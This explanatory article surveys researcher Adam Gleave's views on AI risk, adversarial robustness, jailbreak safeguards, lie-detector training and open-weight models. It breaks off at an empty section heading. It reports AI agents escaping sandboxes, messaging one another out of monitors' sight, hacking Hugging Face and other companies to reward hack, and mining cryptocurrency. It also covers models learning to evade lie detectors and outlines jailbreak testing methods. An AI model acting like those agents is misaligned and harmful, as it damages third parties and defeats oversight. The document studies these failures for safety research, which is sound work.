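# Adam Gleave's public views on AI risk, robustness and governance

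## Gleave's work, his estimate of AI risk and the research he puts first

Adam Gleave is an AI safety researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the safeguards of AI models. He earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, and worked at Google DeepMind with Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving, according to *Adam Gleave*, his profile on FAR.AI's site. FAR.AI tests models before release for developers such as OpenAI, and after release for governments and bodies such as the EU AI Office. Gleave also serves as an expert on the EU AI Act's Scientific Panel and sits on the board of METR, an AI evaluation group, according to AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*.

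His work addresses two kinds of danger. *Misuse* is when a person gets an AI model to help with something harmful, such as a weapon or a cyberattack. *Loss of control* is when an AI system does harm that nobody asked for. *Alignment* researchers try to prevent loss of control by making systems pursue what people want.

Developers use *safeguards* against misuse. These are technical measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help, such as refusal training or a monitor that checks inputs and outputs. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model past its safeguards. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak *universal* if a single reusable one works on about three quarters or more of the harmful requests in a domain, such as explosives. *Defense in depth* means stacking several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. *Adversarial robustness* is how well a system behaves when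 someone searches for inputs that make it fail, rather than how well it behaves on average. A contest is *defense-dominant* if protecting a system is easier or cheaper than attacking it, and *offense-dominant* if the reverse is true. Some knowledge is *dual use*, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, so a model cannot simply refuse to share it. In 2026 FAR.AI drew up a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, a list of known attacks that any frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) should withstand.

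A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, in a stage called *pre-training*. *Pre-training filtering* removes dangerous material from that text so that the model never learns it. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which can add skills but also weaken safeguards. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and people or other models can read it.

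### His view of the risk in 2019 and 2025

When AI Impacts interviewed Gleave in August 2019 for *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, he was still a doctoral student and was less worried about AI than many people in the safety community. He nevertheless saw several reasons to work on safety. Researchers in his field had built superhuman game-playing systems that failed in surprising ways, and they seemed to him more interested in flashy results than in the reliability that aeronautical engineers insist on. There were also technical problems that nobody had solved or ruled out and that might arrive with little warning, including how to get information about what people want into a system at all, and the "inner optimizer", a trained system that ends up pursuing some goal of its own. Since few people worked on any of this, he thought a few more could make a large difference, especially by drawing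 in the rest of the field.

Gleave put about a 10% probability on the view that any system not designed from mathematical principles will be unsafe and will actively deceive its makers. He associated this view with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism. If it was correct, he said, there was "probably nothing we can do". He put another 20–30% on developers solving the problem as a matter of course unless they are completely careless. He assigned the rest to the possibilities in between, where safety work might change the outcome.

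He also put the chance that advanced AI would pose "a significant risk of harm" at 60–70% if no separate safety movement existed. He guessed that safety work at its current pace might bring this down to 30–40%, and to 10–20% at best. These estimates aren't directly comparable with his later, much lower ones, because a significant risk of harm covers much more than an existential catastrophe, and a technology can pose a risk without the harm happening. In the same interview he called himself reasonably optimistic that things would work out even without a safety community.

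Most of that optimism came from finding the arguments for catastrophe incomplete. He felt they went from "superintelligent" to "everyone dies" without explaining the steps between. In his view, such a system would have to outsmart all of humanity working against it, and would start without property or legal protection. He gave about 40% of the weight in his thinking to this skepticism, and most of the rest to the hope that ordinary AI researchers would take up the problems as they came closer. He said he would worry more if he saw evidence that the speculative failures were real, a US–China arms race, or a major accident.

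In September 2025, Gleave told Nathan Labenz on *Full-Stack AI Safety*, an episode of Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he had hoped the failures people predicted a decade earlier would not materialize. Models now cheated on tests and deceived people often enough, he said, that everyone had got used to it. He remained hopeful because quite simple training methods, in which people or another model score a system's answers, had worked much better than he expected.

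He distinguished three levels of AI capability in that interview, because people who argue about dates often have different systems in mind.

- *Powerful tools* can stand in for a technical expert in one domain, for instance by finding flaws in software. Gleave thought these had already arrived for persuasion and were one to two years off for cybersecurity. They bring serious misuse risk but little risk of losing control, since they do not act on their own.
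- *Powerful agents* can carry out a whole cyberattack, from the first break-in to spreading across other systems and copying themselves out. His median was five to seven years for agents as good as the best human testers, though he would not rule out two to three. These are the abilities an AI system would need to escape control.
- *Powerful organizations* of AI systems can do everything a medium-sized company does. Here his median was about 14 years, hence the date of around 2040, with five years still plausible.

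The last date is late because Gleave expects AI's skills to be uneven. AI systems do best where data are plentiful and success is easy to specify, and worst at long, vague projects such as building a business. They must also outperform people who use AI, so humans stay relevant as long as they remain better at something essential. He compared current models to brilliant graduates who never get past their first day of onboarding, able to read the documents but not to keep learning from the job. In 2019, he had already listed the amount of data AI needs to learn anything among its main roadblocks, and gave only a 10–20% chance that small variations on existing techniques would lead to human-level AI.

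Gleave made the 2040 forecast in 2025. The long summary published with his next appearance on the podcast, in July 2026, doesn't mention a revision.

Labenz also asked him about *gradual disempowerment*, the idea that people could slowly lose influence, without any AI revolt, as companies and states come to rely more on AI and less on people. Gleave thinks some of this is likely. FAR.AI received so many AI-written job applications that it had to start screening them with AI, handing over a little judgment without anyone really choosing to. But he expects people to push back when it harms them. If the screening leads to bad hires, he thinks somebody will sell better tools, or employers will switch to work trials or charge a dollar per application. He compares life in a fairly good outcome to that of a third son of European nobility, comfortable but without much say in affairs.

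This reply works only as long as the people who notice the damage can still respond. Gleave conceded that people would lose the structural guarantee they have had until now, that no state or large company could run without them. He was more worried about a small group seizing power in the confusion, or about competition that, like warfare, leaves everyone worse off.

### Ten percent, and how to reach one percent

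In July 2026 Gleave put existential risk from AI at "somewhere near 10%" over the next few decades. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he added that the world could probably reduce this to something like 1% without major research breakthroughs. That would take careful engineering, a good safety culture at the companies, and a rule that nobody deploys the next system before doing the evaluation work. He did not mean stopping AI, and thought progress would still look incredibly fast from the outside.

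He offered no calculation for either number and said he always struggles to pin down such questions. The 10% is not unusual among people who have grown calmer about AI risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. The 1% is more interesting because it implies that developers could avoid most of the danger with what they already know.

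That is true only if dangerous failures show up while they are still small, cheap remedies already exist, and companies use them. Gleave is fairly confident that there will be early warning. He doubts that models will feign good behavior until they are sure of winning, and in 2025 he argued that developers could fine-tune a model to be somewhat hostile and see what it can do. The remedies, he says, cost little next to the billions spent on training, and some, such as pre-training filtering, have done well in tests but are not common practice.

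Gleave doubts the AI companies. "We've had all these warnings and we've disregarded them," he said in July 2026, and he suspects that a third party will have to step in because the developers distrust one another too much. In his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, he argued that "we're only as safe as the least safe model", so one careless company could put everyone at risk.

Gleave has also expressed doubt that training away problems as they appear will be enough. In 2025 he saw a small but not negligible chance that some new behavior would appear suddenly and break this cycle of trial and error. FAR.AI had just seen a harmless case, in which a model in training began referring to itself in the third person as "Stein", a name that appeared nowhere in its training data. He said of the approach, "I don't know if you get past human-level intelligence safely with this". Beyond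 that level, people can no longer reliably judge whether an answer is good.

Geoffrey Irving, Gleave's former colleague at DeepMind and later chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, bases his case on this point. In an interview with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded in June 2026, Irving agreed that the companies' mixture of character training, AI-assisted supervision and monitoring could work. But he expects a "phase shift" when systems become better than their supervisors, and every experiment so far has used systems that have not reached that point. His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. When the team then trained it on poetry as well, the good behavior did not carry over, and the model readily wrote horribly racist poems.

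Irving adds that mistakes are more dangerous in alignment than elsewhere. When a capabilities experiment fails, developers get a weak model and try again, but a bad enough alignment failure may leave no chance to try again. He wants governments to slow development now while researchers work out a theory of which methods will keep working through the transition. He also thinks superintelligence could come within two to three years, though he allows that it could take 10 to 20. Part of his disagreement with Gleave is therefore about timelines, since someone who expects AI to outcompete human organizations only around 2040 can rely much more on learning from mistakes.

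Irving has the stronger argument on the remaining part, at least against the 1% estimate. He only has to show that nobody has evidence from the region where current methods matter most, not that those methods will fail, and Gleave more or less grants this. The 1% is also in tension with Gleave's 2019 estimate, which gave 10% to a world in which the problem is so hard that nothing would help. The two are consistent only if the probability of that world has since dropped about tenfold, or if humanity would find out in time and stop. Gleave does rely on the second possibility. He thinks companies would stop racing if there were really crisp evidence that anyone who builds such a system dies with everyone else. But if Irving is right, such evidence may be hard to get in advance. A good deal of uncertainty about superhuman systems is compatible with the 10% but not with the 1%.

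### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 tested several of these premises. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The tasks were very difficult and required an agent to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without general internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out through an internal service that the sandboxes could reach, left one another messages there, and searched for the answers on other companies' systems. From 10 July they were breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and eventually ran code on dozens of its servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to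 Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July.

Gleave discussed the case that month, before OpenAI had published its full findings. He saw it as a familiar problem with wider effects: *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. He said a model that edits the tests for its own code looks almost cute, whereas this one attacked a third party for a similar reason. He was not very surprised by the alignment failure, since OpenAI had removed the cyber safeguards and its setup might even have encouraged such behavior. He was more struck that Hugging Face noticed first. He called this a "massive control internal monitoring failure" and wondered whether anyone would have found out if the victim had been less careful. He also thought a case at Alibaba was in some ways a closer call,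 because an agent in training had mined cryptocurrency and tried to rent servers elsewhere, which looks more like gathering resources than cheating on a test.

The facts OpenAI published in August strongly support Gleave's view on monitoring. The company already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but did not run them on these tests. A retrospective check showed that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Gleave's worry about unnoticed victims was also sound. The agents had hacked other companies too, and when Anthropic reviewed its own tests, it found that Claude models had broken into three organizations, the earliest in April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

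His relative calm about alignment has held up less well. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorized communication between agents had both become more frequent over a training run that fed into the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. Removing safeguards for a test was therefore only part of the cause. Some agents wrote that what they were doing was probably unauthorized and then carried on, while others refused to take part. METR, on whose board Gleave sits, took part in an outside investigation. The resulting paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines how the agents reasoned and worked together.

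An OpenAI team also had an early warning in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when it saw an agent using the message board, but the people who handled the first security incident in July did not understand what this meant. This fits Gleave's general picture rather well, including the part that worries him. The failure was visible and a remedy existed, but the company did not fully apply it until afterwards, when it also paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold.

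Less than a year before the incident, Gleave had given a median estimate of five to seven years for agents that can carry out a complete attack, with two to three years as the fast case. The July agents do not quite meet his description, because they did not copy themselves out and they had enormous amounts of computing time and one another's help. But they came close enough to make his median look too long. The incident affects his forecast for AI organizations less, because that forecast depends on AI systems' judgment and ability to learn on the job.

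### Catching lies during training

The agents in July wrote their plans where a monitor could have read them. A model that conceals its intentions is a harder problem, and Gleave has called deception "in some ways" the core safety issue. If a model is honest, developers can ask it what it intends to do.

Ordinary training can push the wrong way here. In preference learning, a reviewer picks the better of two answers and the model learns to produce more of what reviewers pick. A reviewer who falls for a plausible lie therefore teaches the model to lie. Experts who could check everything cost too much. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a way to spend the experts' time where it counts:

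1. Developers collect a small set of answers that they know to be truthful or deceptive. They record the model's internal activity as it processes each one, and fit a simple statistical classifier that tells the two apart. This is the lie detector.
2. They run the detector over the much larger set of answers that reviewers are going to judge, and flag every answer that scores above a threshold.
3. Flagged answers go to an expensive, trusted reviewer. The rest go to a cheap reviewer who may be fooled.
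4. The verdicts train a reward model, a second network that predicts what reviewers prefer, and the original model then trains to score well on it. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

The experiments simulate the reviewers with numbers. A truthful answer is worth 1, a lie that slips through 2, and a lie the detector flags −1. The chance that the truthful answer wins a comparison is

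$$P(\text{truth wins}) = \frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t}+e^{R_d}}$$

where $R_t$ and $R_d$ are the values of the truthful and the deceptive answer. An unflagged lie thus beats the truth about 73% of the time, and a flagged one only about 12%. Everything depends on how many lies the detector catches. With a poor detector the method backfires, and more than 80% of answers came out deceptive in experiments that Cundy (2025) described in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*. The model had learned to get past the detector.

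*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, June 2026), which Gleave supervised, tested whether larger models would make this better or worse. Their lies might be easier to detect, but they might also learn more thoroughly which lies the cheap reviewer misses. The team ran the method on Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and escaped detection fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The larger reward models did learn more of the cheap reviewer's preference for lies, but the larger models were also less deceptive before the final stage of training, which outweighed this effect. A second family of models, Qwen, showed a similar but noisier trend. The trend is reliable only for detectors that catch at least 80%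 of lies, and the team ran few experiments at the largest size.

The method is brittle when the detector's training data differ from the task. A detector trained on the same kind of conversation as the task, and set to catch 90% of lies, wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and between 43% and 67% for Qwen in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests of one such dataset. If half the honest answers go to the expensive reviewer, the method no longer saves much. Developers would need examples of lying that cover all the model's tasks, and for many real tasks nobody has them.

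The test conditions also favored the detector. Every comparison paired a truth with a lie, anyone could spot the lie from the conversation alone, and the tests included no reasoning models. The UK AI Security Institute has tested cases closer to the feared one. On models that lie because a prompt tells them to, detectors improved as models became more capable. On models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs, every detector that relied on the model's internal signals did much worse. Gleave had already said in 2025 that none of these methods has a good answer for a model that comes out of pre-training determined to deceive, though he thought pre-training unlikely to produce one. Anthropic adds that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false. For now, the method seems good for stopping training from rewarding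 lies, but much less useful for finding out whether a finished model is hiding something.

The detector is a modest piece of *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside a model. In 2025 Gleave said that ignoring a model's insides would be like tying your hands behind your back, but he had little hope left for the field's most ambitious aim, to reverse-engineer a whole system into something a person can read. His doubts came from experience at FAR.AI, which had worked out most of how a small network plans its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban. The mechanism was "kind of a mess", more like something that had evolved than something an engineer had designed. Understanding it made the network easier to reason about but gave no guarantees.

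He expects more from coarse questions. Researchers might, for example, find the part of a model that represents what people are thinking, and check when it is active. Activity there is expected when the model is writing a user interface, but someone should investigate if it appears over a line of cryptographic code. He has more hope still for training models to be easier to interpret, for instance by separating the sensitive computations from the rest. That would probably make them perform somewhat worse, so it again depends on whether developers are willing to accept that loss.

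## Whether highly capable AI systems stay exploitable

Models that learn to get past a weak lie detector are one example of a problem Gleave has worked on for most of his career. For about a decade he argued that an AI system's average performance can become superhuman while its worst-case performance stays poor. Such a system may win almost every ordinary game and still lose nearly every game to an opponent that has found its weak spot. Its record in normal use is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform when someone looks for its mistakes.

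### From simulated robots to Go

His first evidence came from simulated robots playing simple sports, in experiments he described to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in 2020. A team at OpenAI had trained the robots by *self-play*, in which a system improves by playing against itself, for between 500 million and two billion time steps. Gleave and his colleagues then trained new players solely to beat one particular robot. They used at most 20 million time steps, which took less than a day on a desktop computer.

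In the penalty shootout, the attacking goalkeeper fell over and wriggled on the ground instead of trying to block the ball, and the kicker failed to kick the ball or fell over too. A goalkeeper that moved at random looked much the same to a human but did not have this effect. The attacker was winning purely through what the kicker saw. When the researchers hid the goalkeeper's position from the kicker, the kicker did fine against the attacker, though it did terribly against a normal goalkeeper.

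Gleave admitted that these robots were not champion-level players. He suspected that the method would also work on the neural network inside a top Go program, but that it would be much harder if the program looked ahead, because the attacker would have to fool it even after it had calculated the consequences of a bad move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested whether a highly capable system stays exploitable by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since it was far better than any human and had learned a game that requires withstanding an opponent. Their attacker started from a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with weaker ones. It learned only from its own moves, and it could query KataGo's network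 to predict replies but could not see the network's parameters.

The first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. The team blocked this with a hard-coded rule and ran the training again, and the second attacker exploited a deeper flaw by getting KataGo to leave a large ring-shaped group of its stones open to capture. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The extra search helped KataGo, as Gleave expected, but much less than one might have hoped. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

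Human amateurs can beat the same attacker. It plays Go badly and beats KataGo only by leading it into one kind of blunder that people don't make. The amateurs' wins are the best evidence that the team found a real weakness in KataGo, because an attacker that beat KataGo by being better at Go would have beaten the amateurs too. Human experts have since learned the strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

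One might think that a flaw this specific would be easy to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a paper that Gleave co-supervised, tested three defenses:

- **Training on examples of the attack.** KataGo's developer had added such positions to its training games, and the new version never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computing power as the defense had, and its win rate went from 0% back up to 92%.
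- **Repeated rounds of attack and defense.** After nine rounds, the defender beat nearly every attacker it had already met. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The team built a professional-level program on another architecture, in case the old one was to blame. Ring attacks beat it too.

The defenses did make attacks harder, especially when the defender searched deeply. The final attacker from the nine rounds won only 42% of games against a defender that examined 65,536 positions per move. But most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, and a novice can learn to stop all of them from a short explanation. KataGo had learned to recognize the examples without learning what they had in common. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays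 opponents of equal strength has little incentive to explore strange positions. If so, the result may apply less to language models, which learn in other ways.

### Why a weak overseer matters

A Go program that loses to a trick harms nobody, but Gleave's March 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, argues in four steps why he thought such weaknesses mattered for alignment.

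1. AI systems will stay exploitable. FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system with a non-trivial task that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack.
2. Many plans for aligning a powerful system rely on a second AI system, such as a reward model, to train or check it.
3. The trained system will find the overseer's errors, much as a model learns to lie when its reviewers fall for lies. It needs no ill will for this.
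4. Plans of this kind will therefore produce systems that are good at satisfying the overseer, which may be quite different from what people wanted.

The third step is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a grader is right about 99.9% of answers but wrongly gives top marks to the other 0.1%. A developer draws $N$ answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that the batch contains at least one of these errors is

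$$1-(1-0.001)^N$$

For 10 answers this is about 1%, and for 1,000 answers about 63%. If truly excellent answers are rare, the winner of the larger batch will usually be a mistake. The grader is equally accurate in both cases. The only difference is how hard the developer searched, and training involves a much harder search than either.

The danger varies with how directly the overseer shapes the system. The essay rates it as high for reward models and for *scalable oversight*, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. It is lower for imitation learning, in which a system copies human demonstrations, but copying also limits the system to roughly human performance. It is fairly low for tools that only inspect a finished model. But a developer whose model fails an inspection will probably adjust the training and try again, which gives the system several chances to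 get past the inspection.

FAR.AI gave a 20% probability that robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, 45% that it would be solved afterwards, and 35% that it would never be solved. Solving it required only that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI based the scenario where robustness is solved afterwards partly on cryptography, where codemakers and codebreakers were evenly matched for decades until the codemakers gained the advantage. That scenario would still include a dangerous period, because the overseers of the first transformative systems would be exploitable.

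The essay proposes three research directions. The first is to measure whether robustness improves with scale as fast as ability does, and to look for similar flaws in other superhuman systems, such as chess programs. The second is to look for better training methods, though the field was already crowded and progress had been modest. FAR.AI was keenest on the third, *fault-tolerant alignment*, which accepts that overseers will have flaws and tries to limit the damage. Developers could use several unrelated checks and keep some of them out of training entirely. They could limit how hard the system searches, for instance by choosing among a limited number of answers from a model that imitates people. Or they could regularly return the main system to an earlier saved version and retrain it under the current overseer, which would then only have to avoid being exploited in the same way twice.

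I find the first three steps convincing and the fourth too strong. Many errors do little harm, as the essay acknowledges. A self-driving car that circles the block because of a flaw in its reward is annoying, but not dangerous like one that crashes. Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI's training reinforced cheating, but simple training with imperfect graders has worked better than Gleave expected.

### Does scale fix it?

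The obvious objection to the first step is that AI systems have these weaknesses because they are still immature. Making models larger has solved many problems that years of clever research had not, and it might also make them robust.

FAR.AI followed its own suggestion and measured this in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024). The study used classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, because it is clear when a model gets them wrong. Gleave (2024) said in an October talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, that the models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Increasing size improved robustness, but weakly and unevenly. In the spam task, the attack success rate fell from about 90% to 10%, but this took a nearly thousandfold increase in size, and some other tasks showed little trend.

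Training models on attacks worked much better. When a developer doubled the computing power used for this training, an attacker needed about twice as much to succeed equally often. But the defender was already using orders of magnitude more computing power than the attacker. At a hypothetical ratio of 1,000 to 1, a developer would pay a million dollars to raise the attacker's costs by a thousand dollars. Larger models coped better with kinds of attack they had not been trained on, but Gleave still called the balance "very offense dominated" and noted that larger models are also more valuable to attack.

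Those models were small even for 2024. Better evidence about frontier models comes from the UK AI Security Institute, where Xander Davies works on jailbreaks. He and his colleagues ran a competition in which people attacked many models, and compared each model's resistance with its score on a difficult science test. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$).

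Developers' effort made a much larger difference. The institute's team needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Davies attributes the increase to targeted investment by developers, such as in separate classifiers that watch for harmful exchanges. A single model could take five hours to break on biological misuse and 10 minutes on other harmful requests, which would be strange if general intelligence were what made models harder to break. His team had still broken every model it tried, and he thought the field was "a long way from cracking it".

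So Gleave was right that capability alone would not bring robustness. His pessimism about deliberate effort has held up less well.

### What he changed his mind about

In July 2026 Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that he had spent much of his career arguing that offense would win. He said he now thought the contest over whether attackers can get language models to give detailed help with harmful requests across many turns of conversation was "defense dominant with the right technologies". He did not extend the claim to image classifiers, Go programs or AI systems in general.

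He gave two main reasons. First, an attacker has to get past several defenses, including the model's training to refuse, monitors outside the model, and account bans. Second, the attack has to keep working. Fooling an image classifier takes only one wrong label, but getting real help with a weapon requires a model to understand the harmful aim and go along with it for thousands of tokens (the word fragments models read and write) without any monitor noticing. This is harder because models tend to spell out in their chain of thought what they are about to do. If he could have only one defense, Gleave would choose a monitor that reads both the chain of thought and the answer. His second choice would be training the model to reason about whether to refuse, which also gives the monitor more to read.

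Extra layers of defense help less if they fail on the same inputs. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one layer. Gleave says that real layers are "pretty correlated" and that he would rather have a few strong ones than many weak ones. The 0.1% figure is also an average over some collection of attacks, while a skilled attacker looks for inputs on which all the layers fail. The history of the Go defenses is a reason to doubt that figure.

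A third reason his claim is more plausible is that developers can quickly retrain the monitors around a large model, even though retraining the model itself is slow and expensive. A jailbreak therefore becomes more like an unpatched software flaw, which an attacker can use quietly for a while but will lose by using widely.

Gleave made several exceptions. Well-resourced attackers, such as states and rich criminal gangs, can still break the best models, which takes his own team on the order of weeks. Dual-use requests are even harder to handle, because defenders need the same help as attackers. He pointed out that the closed models had refused to help analyze the Hugging Face break-in, so the investigators turned to an open-weight one. He thinks developers should often permit such requests, but some people will then abuse them.

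*Biology* is an exception for a different reason. It is one of the easier fields to build safeguards for, since experts can draw a fairly clear line between schoolbook knowledge and questions that no model should answer. But society is bad at coping when safeguards fail. Nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses the way programmers can use AI to rewrite vulnerable software, and vaccines still need trials and factories. He expects safeguards in biology mainly to buy time.

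None of this weakens the 2023 argument about overseers much, because the attacker there is the training process. A user who keeps probing a model risks losing the account and alerting the developer, whereas training can make millions of attempts and receives a score for each one. Gleave's point about thousands of tokens of cooperation doesn't help either, since the model that would have to reveal its own misbehavior is the one learning to satisfy the monitor. If developers reward it for chains of thought that look harmless, it may learn only to make them look that way. Layered defenses can still help if developers keep some checks out of training, as the essay recommended. But Gleave's change of mind about jailbreaks isn't evidence that AI systems can safely train one another.

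### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI published its main evidence on current safeguards the same month. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced a ranking of four closed models and the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the full methods in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report to which Gleave contributed.

The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester assembled the other 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The team first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. It tested those that worked on at least half on 24 more, and those that passed that round on the full set of 72. To count as universal, an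 attack had to work on at least 75% of that set in any one domain.

The cost measure is the average amount an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend on random search before finding one universal jailbreak. When the search found none, the team calculated a lower bound instead. A thousand failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so they don't prove that no such jailbreak exists.

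| Model | Found in 1,000 random attacks | Found in 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

About 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks against Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert mostly succeeded in the same domains as random search, so a cheap automated test shows a developer where the weak points are.

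The results also support Davies's view that effort matters most. The expert had found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the earlier Grok 4.3, but none of them worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as before, or weaker. Gleave says this is because every developer began with biology and safeguards need about a year of refinement. He suspects that chemical, nuclear and explosive threats were never any developer's top priority.

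Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection is fair, since the automated graders checked whether an answer was compliant, relevant and detailed, but nobody checked whether it was correct or would help an attacker. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model much less accurate, though newer work at Anthropic suggests that this effect nearly disappears in frontier models. The outside experts who reviewed the requests were also less sure that the chemistry and explosives requests were clearly about misuse.

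The objection is weaker against the comparison between models, because all four received the same requests and two of them resisted the attacks. Half of the 72 requests in each domain were also plainly harmful, so even an attack that succeeded on all 36 technical requests had to succeed on 18 of the plainly harmful ones to reach 75%. The graders missed about 24% of real successes and counted about 2% of failures as successes, so the counts are more likely too low than too high.

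The team also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker watches how a model responds and adjusts. This is the more serious limitation, and it affects the results for the two models that withstood the tests. It also makes the dollar figures poor estimates of what a determined attacker would pay, though they are still useful for comparing models. FAR.AI's tests found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute's experts had already found one for cyber misuse, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute then found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours. It adds that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks that the institute reported.

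These jailbreaks supported long cyberattack tasks and apparently left the model's skills intact, so they are the kind of attack that Gleave says defenders can beat. OpenAI had meanwhile used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If "defense-dominant" means that protecting a model takes fewer resources than breaking it once, cyber safeguards were not defense-dominant in July 2026. Gleave's claim is more defensible if defense is judged by how long a jailbreak works before the developer notices and patches it, but FAR.AI's leaderboard does not measure that.

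## How risky open-weight and fine-tunable models are

Gleave's optimism about jailbreaks depends on a company controlling users' access to the model. The monitors he trusts most run on the developer's computers, and only the developer can ban an account or quickly patch a weakness. The kind of access the developer gives determines how much of that protection remains.

Most people use *closed models*, where the developer keeps the parameters, or weights, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model by supplying training examples, but the company runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. With an open-weight model, users have the weights on their own machines. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), which Gleave co-wrote, divides safeguards into four types, and these hold up differently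 under the three kinds of access.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Closed model that customers can fine-tune | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model | Available | Available, but customers may train some of it back in | Available, but anyone may train it back in |
| Training the model to refuse | Available | Further training can weaken it | Users can remove it |
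| Monitoring inputs and outputs | Available | Available | Users can leave it out |
| Banning users or withdrawing the model | Available | Available | Impossible |

Gleave's argument about open weights runs as follows:

1. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can neither take it back nor watch what they do with it.
2. People with enough skill and computing power can train the refusals away.
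3. The danger of a release therefore depends on what the model knows, whatever it declines to say.

Hardly anyone disputes that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Supporters of open weights concede it, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives it as a reason for his skepticism about open weights. The claim about refusals needs more evidence than the claim about irreversibility, and FAR.AI has collected a good deal of it.

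### What fine-tuning does to refusals

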